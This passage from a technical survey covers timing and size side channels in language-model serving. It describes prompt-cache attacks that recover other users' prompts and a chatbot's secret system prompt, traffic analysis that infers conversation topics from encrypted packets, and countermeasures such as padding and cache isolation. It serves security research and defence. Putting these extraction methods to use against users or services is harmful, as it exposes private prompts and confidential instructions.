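PROMPTPEEK, the attack by Wu and colleagues, exploits SGLang's rule for choosing which waiting request to serve next, so the attacker does not need to measure exact delays. The engine serves the requests with the longest cached beginning first, to reuse as much of its cache as possible. In the epilepsy example, suppose the attacker has already recovered "write to my employer about my" and wants the next token.

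1. The attacker's own language model proposes likely next tokens, such as "salary", "holiday" and "epilepsy". It also picks one very unlikely token, such as "%", as a dummy.
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests, each consisting of the known words and "%". These keep the server busy, so later requests have to queue. The attacker then sends the candidates, followed by a second group of dummies.
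3. The first dummies put their own text in the cache. Every dummy in the queue now matches one token more than a wrong candidate does. The right candidate matches just as many as the dummies, because the victim's prompt is in the cache.
4. The engine moves the wrong candidates behind the second group of dummies. If the reply to a candidate arrives before that group's replies, the candidate is right.

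If the order is clear, one test per candidate is enough, so the attacker avoids the problem of repeating a measurement. The attacker needs to know how the engine orders requests and which tokeniser the model uses. Wu and colleagues also gave the attacker the same model the victim used, to propose candidates.

They tested the attack against Llama 2 13B running on a single A100, using three collections of prompts. The table shows how many prompts the attack recovered completely.

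| What the attacker already knows | Fill-in templates (180) | Role instructions (153) | Simple tasks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 120 | 899 |
| The template, but not the user's input | 170 | 151 | 997 |
| The user's input and the answer, but not the template | 102 | 150 | 995 |

Wu and colleagues report higher success rates for the three rows (95%, 99% and 98%) because they also count partly recovered prompts. The average number of candidates tested per token ranged from 18 to 212. Knowing the template helps most with short personal details. For a request to calculate body mass index and plan meals, testing 60 candidates revealed the user's sex, age, weight and height.

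These counts leave out the dummies. The server handled up to 16 requests at once, and the attack needs more than 16 dummies on each side of the candidates, which makes at least 34 per round. These tests sent one candidate per round, so the 60 candidates would need at least 2,040 dummies. An attacker can reduce this number by sending more candidates in each round, but some of those candidates will be unnecessary.

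### Stealing a system prompt

Song and colleagues measured the TTFT directly, so their attack does not depend on how the engine orders its queue. Their main target was a chatbot's secret system prompt. The attacker could use the chatbot like anyone else and also send prompts directly to the SGLang server behind it. Any message to the chatbot put the system prompt into the cache. The attacker could therefore clear the cache, send the chatbot a message to restore the entry, and measure again, which is not possible when the target is another user's private message.

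To allow for changes in the server's speed, they sent each guess together with a control prompt that ended in a rare, wrong token and compared how long the two took. With a single comparison, they recognised 88% of hits but mistook 10% of misses for hits. With 50 candidates, about five wrong tokens would look right. By combining ten comparisons, they recognised 99% of hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits.

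In the full attack, 89% of the recovered tokens were correct. Each token took 5.57 guesses on average, or about 111 queries, since every guess needed ten measurements and ten controls. This count does not include clearing the cache. Clearing it before each of a token's roughly 56 measurements, excluding controls, would add more than 800 requests and nearly five minutes per token.

The attack seldom recovered much of a prompt. Out of 200 system prompts, the 50 best recoveries averaged 17.9 tokens, and the longest was 81. Recovery usually fell short because the language model that proposed candidate tokens did not find the right one within the 80 guesses allowed for each position. The researchers had trained that model on other prompts from the same synthetic collection, so an unusual system prompt would probably be harder to steal.

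The attacks still work on more recent models. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reproduced three published attacks on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models to test a defence that delays suspicious replies.

### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores finished answers instead of keys and values. Software such as GPTCache turns each new prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and compares it with the vectors of earlier prompts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default, it returns the earlier answer without running the model. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take several seconds, so ordinary network noise doesn't hide the difference. The attacker doesn't have to reproduce the victim's wording. A hit also returns an answer written for someone else, which may contain private details.

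Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could link a named person to a medical condition. The simulated victim sent variously worded requests for a meeting agenda about a patient's treatment, along with other requests. The attacker knew what kind of request to expect and sent up to five versions of it, chosen to resemble many possible phrasings without triggering cache hits on each other. Clearing the cache between rounds took 1,000 unrelated requests. The table shows how often each kind of victim request produced a hit.

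| Victim's request | One probe | Five probes |
|---|---|---|
| Right name and condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Right name, different condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Different name, right condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The average false-alarm rate for five probes was 5.6%, but half of the requests in this average were unrelated, which makes them easy to rule out. For an attacker who knows the patient's name and wants to find the condition, the rate is 15.2%. If that attacker tries ten conditions, one of which is right, the nine wrong ones will produce about 1.4 hits on average, so more than half of the hits will be false.

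In August 2024, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock and an Alibaba platform documented semantic caching as a supported feature. Developers can also add it with software such as GPTCache. Whether strangers share the stored answers depends on how developers set up each application's cache.

### An audit of commercial services

Song and colleagues also looked for prefix caching in 11 commercial services by repeating identical requests and checking whether later replies came faster. Faster replies show that a service caches prompts, but not that one customer can hit another's entries. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a test that distinguishes caches shared between customers from private ones, and applied it to 17 providers in September and October 2024.

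The researchers used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, with one token per letter, so it was practically impossible for it to match anyone else's prompt by accident. To produce a hit, the victim's account sent a prompt up to 25 times, and the attacker's account then sent one with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. To produce a miss, the attacker's account sent a new prompt. Because the researchers controlled both accounts, they could start each trial with fresh letters and repeat the measurement as often as they liked, which a real attacker cannot do.

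They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_hit(t) be the share of replies in the first group that arrived within time t, and F_miss(t) the same for the second group. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Without caching, both groups of timings come from the same distribution, so D is close to zero except by chance. The researchers counted a result as positive only if a gap that large had a probability below 10^−8 of arising by chance, and they lowered this threshold further when they ran several tests. With 250 timings per group, 10^−8 corresponds to a D of about 0.27. D would have this value if, at the moment of the widest gap, 60% of the suspected hits but only 33% of the misses had arrived. The most demanding version of the test used about 34 million prompt tokens but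 cost less than $9 for each chat model.

The test found caching at eight providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected only an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

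More than half of the services also included the server's processing time in their replies, often in undocumented fields. An attacker who reads that number avoids network noise.

The audit also revealed a detail that OpenAI had not published about its embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. Assuming that the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, each of its tokens draws only on earlier ones, as in a chatbot. In some embedding models, every token draws on the whole text, so changing the last word changes all the stored vectors and rules out prefix caching. OpenAI's model produced cache hits on prompts with different endings, and the returned vector changed with the ending, so the service was not just repeating an old result. The numbers in the vector also differed slightly between hits and misses, by about 0.0001 or less. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service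 stored its cache at lower numerical precision.

The providers learned of the results in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the results were published.

### Who can share a cache now

By November 2026, OpenAI's documentation stated that prompt caches were not shared between organisations or processing regions. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that, on the company's own service, even workspaces within the same organisation have separate caches. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* states that Azure subscriptions do not share caches, which rules out the kind of sharing that the 2024 audit found there.

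The evidence on DeepSeek and Google's Gemini models is older. DeepSeek said in 2024 that it kept a separate cache for each user, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this from the token counts in its replies. They detected no caching in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but this does not show how Google's newer models behave.

| Service | Who can share cached prompts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organisation, within one region | OpenAI, November 2026 |
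| Claude, Anthropic's own service | Members of one workspace | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or managed by Google | Members of one organisation | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription | Microsoft |
| DeepSeek | Users of one account | Gu and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No caching detected | Gu and colleagues, 2024 |

These limits separate the provider's customers, but a customer may be a company whose application has thousands of users. If the application sends all their prompts through one account, the provider treats those users as a single customer. OpenAI lets developers assign each user a separate cache key and recommends this partly as protection against "cache-hit probing", but the key is optional.

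Anyone who calls OpenAI's or Anthropic's models directly sees how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache, so an attacker inside the same organisation can detect a cache hit without timing the response. Users of an application normally see only the finished answer and have to infer a hit from its timing.

Both companies also limit where a match can end. Anthropic's service writes an entry only at a point the developer marks or, with automatic caching, at the end of the last suitable part of the prompt. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI looks for matches only at marked points and at the ends of certain messages. An attacker must then guess a whole message to get a hit, so the ten unknown tokens in the earlier example need up to 50^10 guesses instead of 500. The minimum length for a cached prompt is 1,024 tokens on these OpenAI models and 512 on Anthropic's newest ones. A long system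 prompt can meet this minimum even if the user types only a few words.

### How much private text an attacker could recover

The token-by-token attacks worked on quiet test servers with convenient prompts. Heavy traffic, eviction and unknown templates could defeat them in practice, and much of the evidence supports this concern. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from real services and failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Even for whole prompts, cache hits became harder to recognise below about 1,000 tokens, and very short prompts gave results no better than chance.

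PROMPTPEEK also has to finish before the server evicts the victim's prompt. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the average length recovered stayed steady up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, the cache filled sooner and the attack recovered less. It also recovered less when the GPU had under 70 GB of usable memory.

Eviction may be less of an obstacle on services that keep cached prompts for longer. OpenAI can keep them for up to 24 hours by moving them to other storage. A large service also spreads its traffic over many machines, and a guess can produce a hit only on the machine that holds the victim's prompt. But OpenAI chooses the machine partly by a hash of the prompt's first tokens, to make legitimate hits more likely. This also tends to send an attacker's guess to the right machine, provided the attacker belongs to the same organisation.

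Unpredictable text is the hardest obstacle for an attacker. Wu and colleagues needed fewer than ten candidates for more than 90% of the tokens they recovered, but the rest could take thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 candidates without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another prompt, 1,200 candidates were not enough to find the first token of a Turkish sentence. A single missing token stops the attack, since every later guess has to include it. Names, account numbers and passwords are often the most private and least predictable parts of a prompt.

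Neither Wu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues recovered a stranger's free text from a commercial service. If caches are separated as the large providers now describe, an outsider would first have to get into the victim's organisation or use the same application.

### Checking a guess about a document

The objection is much weaker when the attacker only wants to know whether someone has sent a particular text, because one correct guess is enough and a long text produces a large time difference. At 0.45 milliseconds per token, a hit on a 12,000-token document saves more than 5 seconds, while a hit on a ten-token question saves less than 5 milliseconds, which variations in load can easily hide.

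Song and colleagues tested this with an application that summarised PDF files using DeepSeek's commercial service. They followed DeepSeek's guidelines in building it and sent all users' requests through one developer account. The victim uploaded 100 documents from a list of 200, each roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long. To find out which ones, the attacker submitted all 200 and counted any reply that began within two seconds as a hit. Over five rounds, the attack was 89% accurate on average, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

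An attacker could use this to learn that a law firm is studying a particular company's contracts, or that an investor is reading its accounts. The attacker must already have an exact copy of the file and must check it before the cached entry expires. When Song and colleagues ran their tests, entries at OpenAI and Anthropic expired after about five minutes without use. Five minutes is still Anthropic's default, but entries for OpenAI's newest models now last at least 30 minutes.

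## What response timing reveals to a network observer

Separate prompt caches don't protect against a network observer, who records the encrypted traffic between a user and the model and tries to infer the conversation's topic.

### What encryption leaves visible

Users normally reach a chatbot through TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure web pages. TLS makes a message unreadable but hardly changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as a simple sum:

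encrypted size = original size + constant

Suppose a server sends each token in its own message, and "flu" and "pneumonia" are both single tokens. The message containing "pneumonia" is then six bytes longer, and an observer can see both this difference and when each message arrives. TLS does not guarantee that the size or timing of messages will be hidden, so this is not a flaw in the protocol.

Message sizes and the gaps between messages are separate channels. The size of a message depends on what the server puts in it, not on how busy the network is. The gap between two messages depends on how fast the model generates text, but also on the server's load and on delays along the route. Only the gaps are a timing side channel in the strict sense. But anyone who can record either sizes or gaps can record both, and many attacks combine them, so their headline results can't show how much timing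 alone reveals.

An early attack used message sizes alone to work out the length of every token in an answer, then used a language model to propose sentences with words of those lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for its customers, responded by adding a random amount of text to each message.

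### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks a small model's drafts, is the best-known reason that the gaps between tokens carry information. Suppose the answer so far is "Take the tablets with". The small model drafts four more tokens, "a glass of milk". The large model accepts "a", "glass" and "of", but replaces "milk" with "water". The server sends "a glass of water", and the small model starts its next draft from there. If the small model takes 2 milliseconds per token and the large model takes 30 milliseconds per pass, these four tokens take 38 milliseconds, compared with 120 without the drafts. If the large model had rejected "a", the same 38 milliseconds would have produced only one token.

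A network observer may be able to infer the number of accepted tokens from packet size or timing. If the server sends all the tokens from one pass together, more accepted tokens make a larger packet. If it sends them separately, they arrive in a burst followed by a pause.

Speculative execution in processors inspired speculative decoding. Both make a guess, check it and roll back if it was wrong. In a Spectre attack, a wrong guess exposes data that the victim's code was supposed to protect. In speculative decoding, the draft model normally reads only the conversation that the large model also reads, so no memory protection fails, and the rejected tokens never leave the server. However, an observer can see the number of accepted tokens in the ordinary output. This requires no gadget or code on the server, but it reveals only how predictable each part of the answer was, not the server's keys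 or another user's prompt.

Carlini and Nasr list several other methods whose amount of computation varies with the text. A mixture-of-depths model skips some of its layers for tokens that need less computation. Medusa adds extra outputs to the large model so that it can draft its own next tokens, and lookahead decoding drafts from short word sequences it has already produced. Storing the model's weights at lower precision speeds up all tokens equally, so it does not create this leak. An attacker can also exploit the checking step to slow a server down. *Speedbumps* (2026) describes inputs that make speculative decoding less efficient.

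### Recognising a topic from the gaps

Carlini and Nasr first tested five of these methods on an open-source server, using only the gaps between packets. The observer sent each of two prompts to the server about 100 times and trained a simple statistical model on the timings. One prompt asked for 50 random numbers and the other for the first 50 numbers in order. The observer could then almost always tell which of the two a user had sent.

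In a more realistic test, a simulated user asked either for medical advice or for help with programming. The observer had trained on other conversations and had not seen these exact questions. After ten messages, the observer identified the topic correctly 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper's abstract reports precision of over 90%.

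The results for commercial services were narrower. Carlini and Nasr compared easy requests, such as counting to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered both at the same speed. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on them. The attack became more accurate with each release. On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model they tested, the attack distinguished the two number prompts with 94.7% accuracy.

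On Claude 3 Opus, an attack using only timing was right just 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so an observer could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held. When Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to correct the timings, accuracy rose to 100%.

Researchers used the timing of a single answer on the ChatGPT website to tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time. For stories in one of ten languages, they identified the language about 49% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They used only the first 400 packets of each story so that its total length would not reveal the language.

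Carlini and Nasr also tested a defence that releases one token at fixed intervals and sends an empty message whenever no token is ready, so the gaps between messages reveal nothing. With an interval of 10 milliseconds, users would notice almost no delay, but traffic would grow by 50% to 300%. With 80 milliseconds, traffic would grow by less than 10%, but each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. The observer can still measure the length of the whole answer, unless the server keeps sending empty messages after the end, and can read packet sizes unless the server makes them equal.

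### Questions that only the large model can answer

An attacker who can add text to a user's prompt can learn much more, even without seeing the reply. In Carlini and Nasr's example, the prompt contains a secret number. The attacker adds a question, such as whether the first digit is a 7, and measures the delay before the second token of the answer.

1. The small model always drafts "no", because the question is too hard for it.
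2. If the first digit is not 7, the large model agrees. The tokens drafted after "no" may be right as well, so the second token can follow immediately.
3. If the digit is 7, the large model replaces "no" with "yes" and discards the rest of the draft. The second token has to wait for a new round.

The attacker tries the other digits in the same way, then moves on to the next position. A plain version of the question revealed the answer 56.2% of the time, hardly better than chance, because both models usually answered it correctly. Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o rephrase the question repeatedly and kept the versions that worked best. The final wording, "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?", succeeded 97.2% of the time.

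Another attack sought to identify which of 1,000 known questions a user had asked, and succeeded every time. The attacker made the user's device send the same question with 100 different additions, such as an instruction to speak like a pirate, and combined the timings. Both attacks require the victim's device to repeat a private prompt many times with text the attacker has chosen, so they are a risk mainly for users of a malicious application.

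### Accepted tokens and packet size

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) compared the two channels directly. The observer had a list of 50 questions that a patient might ask a medical chatbot. The observer sent each question up to 30 times, recorded the traffic, and tried to identify a question from the traffic of a single new answer. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

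For the most realistic test, the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on a rented GPU more than 1,500 miles from the user. Packet sizes identified 77.6% of the questions, and timing identified 14.4%. To test timing under the conditions of the earlier ChatGPT attack, they had changed vLLM to send each token separately. When they added simulated delays from a busy server, timing identified 6.4%. This is consistent with Carlini and Nasr, because a signal that can separate two prompts may still be too weak to pick one out of 50.

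These figures are for a low temperature, a setting that makes the model's answers less random. At a temperature of 1.0, answers to the same question vary more, and accuracy fell to 24% for sizes and 4.8% for timing.

Accuracy also fell when the observer did not know the exact questions. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase all 50 and tested the attack against three other forms of speculative decoding. The observer identified 19% to 40% of the rephrased questions from packet sizes. They then trained the observer on a separate list of common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the guessed disease had symptoms similar to those of the real one. By this looser standard, 23% to 36% of guesses were correct, compared with 6% for random guesses from the same list.

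One of these systems, REST, also leaked data from outside the conversation. It takes its drafts from a stored collection of text instead of a small model, so if several tokens arrive together, that sequence must be in the collection. Wei and colleagues, acting as an ordinary user, extracted about 200,000 sequences in three hours from a collection of 120,000 conversations. Operators can avoid this by drafting only from public text.

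### How long the whole answer takes

Even if the server sends the answer all at once, an observer can estimate how many tokens it contains from the total response time, because a model usually takes about the same time for each token. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this to find out which language a user was translating into.

Tokenisers divide text in some languages into much smaller pieces than in others. In Tower, one of the translation models tested, Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. If two translations are both 300 bytes long but one takes 2 seconds and the other 4, the slower one has half as many bytes per token, which suggests a language like Korean. The observer also compares the translation's size with the original's, since some scripts take more bytes than others for the same content.

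Using both clues and 50 requests from the same user, the attack identified the language with an average precision of 76% to 83% on three models. Its identifications of Chinese and Russian were always correct. In a related test that gave the observer exact token counts, precision was 48% after one request and 82.5% after 50. The attack therefore suits an observer who can watch the same person for some time. It depends on message sizes as well as timing.

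Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tried a similar attack on models that sort texts into two classes and explain their choice. Such a model may write longer explanations for one class than the other, for instance when it judges whether two arguments are similar. On GPT-4o, running on OpenAI's servers, the attack was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had increased the difference in length by giving the model sample answers with longer explanations for one class. With balanced samples, even an observer who knew the exact token count could identify a smaller open model's answer only 63% to 67% of the time.

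Server load makes this attack harder. On the open models, which handled one request at a time, the correlation between token count and response time was at least 0.987. On GPT-4o it was 0.37, partly because the time per token could more than double as the load changed. The attacker can compensate by sending their own requests every minute to measure the current speed, which raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on one of the five test days.

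Hiding the output length slows some models much more than others. Delaying every translation until the slowest language would have finished adds an average of 93% to the response time on Tower, but about 13% on the other two models. Asking for a 60-word explanation reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but had no such effect on Google's Gemma 2.

### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, ran a larger test on 28 commercially available models to see whether an observer could pick out one sensitive topic among ordinary conversations. They chose the legality of money laundering, had a language model write 100 versions of the question, and sent each version 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The observer's software trained on 80 of the versions and had to recognise answers to the other 20.

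The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the software flags. A perfect attack would score 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or put random guessing at 50%.

According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Most of the signal came from sizes. Timing alone scored between 58% and 85%, using the best of three classifiers for each model. On Mistral Large, for example, sizes scored 100% and timing 64%. Timing did slightly better than sizes on three Gemini models, which sent about 18 to 56 tokens at a time, making the length of each token harder to infer.

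The researchers then projected the results to a more realistic case in which only one conversation in about 10,000 is on the topic. False alarms matter much more here. If f is the share of unrelated conversations that the software flags by mistake,

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × f)

At a recall of 20%, even one false alarm per 10,000 conversations would reduce precision to 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%. The projected precision for 17 models is nevertheless 100%, which means that the software raised no false alarms on the test questions at that setting.

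The test was too small to show that the false-alarm rate is this low. For several models, precision falls to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce this figure, so the test sets were probably about that size. If the software raises no false alarms on 2,300 such questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.13%, at 95% confidence. Precision would then be about 1.5%, and nearly every flagged user would be innocent. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

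However, a determined observer could collect more data than the researchers did. In an additional test with about 121,000 recorded GPT-4o conversations, the attack kept improving as the training set grew.

### Padding, batching and decoys

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini against an observer who used both packet sizes and timing. Padding adds random text to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and injection adds decoy packets at random times.

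| Countermeasure | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These measures were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini. On most of the other models tested, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. Decoys made a larger difference on Grok 3 mini, where the score from sizes alone fell from 90% to 72%. They had less effect on the score from timing alone, which fell only from 79.6% to 75.9% for GPT-4o mini. Decoys also double or triple the traffic.

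Random padding does not change the time between messages. It also hides the length of a single token much better than the length of the whole answer, because the random amounts partly cancel out over many messages. Suppose a server adds between 0 and 16 random bytes to each of 400 tokens. The total padding averages 3,200 bytes, with a standard deviation of 98. An observer who subtracts the average can estimate the length of an 1,800-byte answer to within about 5%.

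Padding every message to the same size avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues found that when messages were padded to 1,024 bytes, their size-based attack did no better than chance, but the padding required 230 times as much data. That figure counts only the text, which averaged about 4.5 bytes per message. If each message also had a 150-byte wrapper, like the one around Claude 3's tokens, padding would make it less than eight times as large. A padded answer of 400 messages would come to under half a megabyte.

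Random padding added less overhead, and it worked better in the tests by Wei and colleagues than in Whisper Leak. Padding of up to 48 bytes brought the observer's accuracy close to chance on two of their systems and reduced it from 100% to 27% on REST. But their observer had to pick one of 50 questions, which takes more detailed information than recognising one topic, the task in Whisper Leak.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random length to streamed responses, and Mistral did much the same. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its service too small to matter in practice. It advises users to choose a provider with such protections, turn off streaming, and avoid discussing highly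 sensitive topics on untrusted networks.

A language model provider's defences do not always protect people who use applications built on its model. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building such applications and found full defences in only one. For example, a company that builds its own medical chatbot often passes the model's output through separate software, which may not add padding.

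NetEcho also tries to recover the conversation itself. The attacker first uses the same application to build a database of conversations and their traffic. For each victim, the software looks up conversations with similar traffic, and a language model writes an answer that fits both these examples and the recorded packets. Another model then proposes a prompt that could have led to that answer. On medical and legal data, Zhang, Wu and colleagues report recovering about 70% of the information on average, despite the defences in use. They count a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar in meaning, so a successful reconstruction may describe the right subject without giving the user's actual words.

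### Timing and sizes in later tests

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test in which timing did better than sizes. The researchers ran ten open models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, repeating each prompt 100 times. The observer had to place each prompt in one of six categories, such as summarising, programming or mathematics. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data.

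The table compares the two channels across the studies. The figures for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are precision-recall scores, and the others are accuracies.

| Test | Chance | Timing alone | Sizes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 medical questions (Wei and colleagues) | 2% | 14.4% | 77.6% |
| One topic, GPT-4o mini on OpenAI (McDonald and Bar Or) | 50% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| One topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro (McDonald and Bar Or) | 50% | 83.4% | 78.5% |
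| Six categories (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 16.7% | 55.4% | 49.1% |

The six categories are broad, and a model's pace may differ more between a summary and a calculation than between two medical answers. The traffic also never crossed a busy network or came from a server with other customers, which made it easier to identify the category from timing. All the information from the response together identified the category 67.4% of the time. The size of the user's message and the other request traffic identified it 51.7% of the time, largely because people who want a summary paste in a long text.

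Pouryousef and colleagues could also identify which of the ten models had produced an answer, with 95.7% accuracy, or 66.5% from timing alone. This helps an attacker who has prepared a separate classifier for each model. In another test, groups of AI agents worked together on ten kinds of task. The observer identified the kind of task about 85% of the time from all the traffic. Without size information, accuracy was 54% to 59%, compared with 10% by chance.

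### From test sets to real users

All these tests make the observer's work easier than it would be on a real network. In the money-laundering test, every target question was about the law on money laundering, while the others were about topics such as rainbows and plant cells. The software may have learned to recognise any answer that explains why something is illegal. If so, it would also flag questions about tax fraud, but the test would rarely show this because a random sample from Quora would contain few such questions.

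Two results suggest that traffic depends on the subject as well as the type of answer. Wei and colleagues repeated their test with 50 questions that all began "What are the symptoms of", and accuracy did not fall. Zhang, Wu and colleagues classified legal texts by type of contract clause with about 90% accuracy. But the observer in Wei's test had already recorded the exact questions, and the one in Zhang and Wu's knew which application the user had opened.

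Relying on a closed list of questions is a bigger problem for attacks that try to identify an exact question. A medical chatbot with a fixed menu of questions comes close to Wei and colleagues' test conditions. For a general chatbot, which has no such menu, their results with rephrased questions are a better guide to what an observer could learn.

Changes at the provider can also make an attack fail without warning. Carlini and Nasr trained their timing attack once and repeated it for a month. It kept working on Claude 3 and slowly became less accurate on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, accuracy suddenly dropped to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An attacker can retrain, but has to notice the change and collect new recordings for every affected model. Even a retrained attack gives only a probability. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which considers traffic analysis as a way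 for companies to find unauthorised AI agents on their computers, lists the need to train separately for each model as a drawback.

An internet provider or a government would have the resources for this work, and could reduce false alarms by watching the same people for longer. Suppose the software catches 20% of conversations on a forbidden topic and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If 10,000 users who never discuss the topic each have one conversation, it flags about ten of them. If each has five conversations and the observer acts only after two flags, the expected number of users wrongly singled out falls to about 0.1. A user who discusses the topic in all five conversations still has a 26% chance of being caught. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If some people habitually ask innocent questions that produce similar traffic, there would be more false alarms than it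 predicts.

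## Constant-time code and neural networks

Constant-time code is code whose running time reveals nothing about the secrets it handles. Programmers of cryptographic software write it by following three rules:

- No branch may depend on a secret. This includes the number of times a loop repeats.
- No memory address may depend on a secret.
- No instruction whose duration varies with its inputs, such as division on many processors, may take a secret as input.

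The password check that stops at the first wrong byte breaks the rule about branches:

```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if guess[i] != password[i]: return "wrong"
return "right"
```

A constant-time version always examines all 16 bytes:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (guess[i] XOR password[i])
return diff == 0
```

XOR gives zero if two bytes are equal and some other number if they differ. OR keeps every 1 bit that has appeared so far, so diff is zero at the end only if all 16 bytes matched. A guess with a wrong first byte now goes through the same steps as one with a wrong last byte.

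A similar change works for tables. A program that needs entry 37 of a 256-entry table can read all 256 entries and keep the right one with a conditional move. This instruction either copies a value or leaves the old one in place, without branching.

The running time of constant-time code doesn't depend on the secret, but it can still vary between runs. The check above may take ten times as long if another program has just pushed the check's data out of the CPU cache. Encrypting a long message also takes longer than encrypting a short one, which is acceptable if the length is public. The programmer therefore has to decide what counts as secret. This is harder for a language model than for a cipher, because the length of an answer can reveal something about its content.

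### Where the rules fall short

Compilers have to preserve a program's results, but not its timing. In the loop above, diff can never return to zero once it becomes nonzero, so a compiler would be free to stop the loop early. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found that real compilers similarly added branches to constant-time code to skip slow operations that were often unnecessary, and split complicated conditions into several branches. Slight changes to the source code could bring such a branch back, so programmers can hardly avoid the problem unless they examine the compiled program.

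Code that is constant-time on one processor may leak on another, because the chip determines whether an instruction takes longer for some inputs.

Some processors also have prefetchers that look for values in memory that resemble addresses and load whatever is stored at those addresses. Gao and colleagues observed this in tests on the Intel i9-13900K. A secret can therefore affect the cache even if the program never uses it as an address. According to *SplittingSecrets* (2026), Apple's A-series and M-series chips have such prefetchers, as do Intel's processors from the 13th generation onwards.

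GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, used the prefetcher in Apple's M-series chips to steal keys from constant-time cryptographic programs. The attacker sends the program inputs chosen to make an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about part of the key is right. If the guess is right, the prefetcher loads data from that address, and the attacker detects the change in the cache. *SplittingSecrets* proposes a compiler that stores secrets in memory with a prefix so that the prefetcher does not find a valid address in them.

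### Speculative constant time

Speculative execution causes a more general problem, because it can run paths that the programmer ruled out. *Abstract Interpretation under Speculative Execution* (Wu and Wang, 2019) gives an example with a 512-line cache. A program loads a table that fills 510 lines, reads a variable p, and then reads one of two other variables depending on p. Everything fits in the cache, so a later table lookup is always a hit, whichever entry the secret selects. But if the processor mispredicts the branch, it loads both variables. That makes 513 lines, so the cache evicts the oldest one, which holds the start of the table. The lookup is now slow if the secret selects an entry in that line and fast otherwise.

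This program breaks the rule about addresses and relies on preloading the table instead. But a program that follows all three rules in normal execution can still leak. In Spectre variant 1, the victim's code uses only public data as an address until a mispredicted bounds check makes it read a secret and use that as the address instead.

Speculative constant time is a stricter standard that covers these cases. Consider two runs of a program with the same public inputs but different secrets, and let the attacker decide how the processor predicts every branch. The program meets the standard if, for every sequence of predictions d,

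observations(run 1, d) = observations(run 2, d)

where the observations are the branch conditions, the memory addresses and the inputs of variable-duration instructions.

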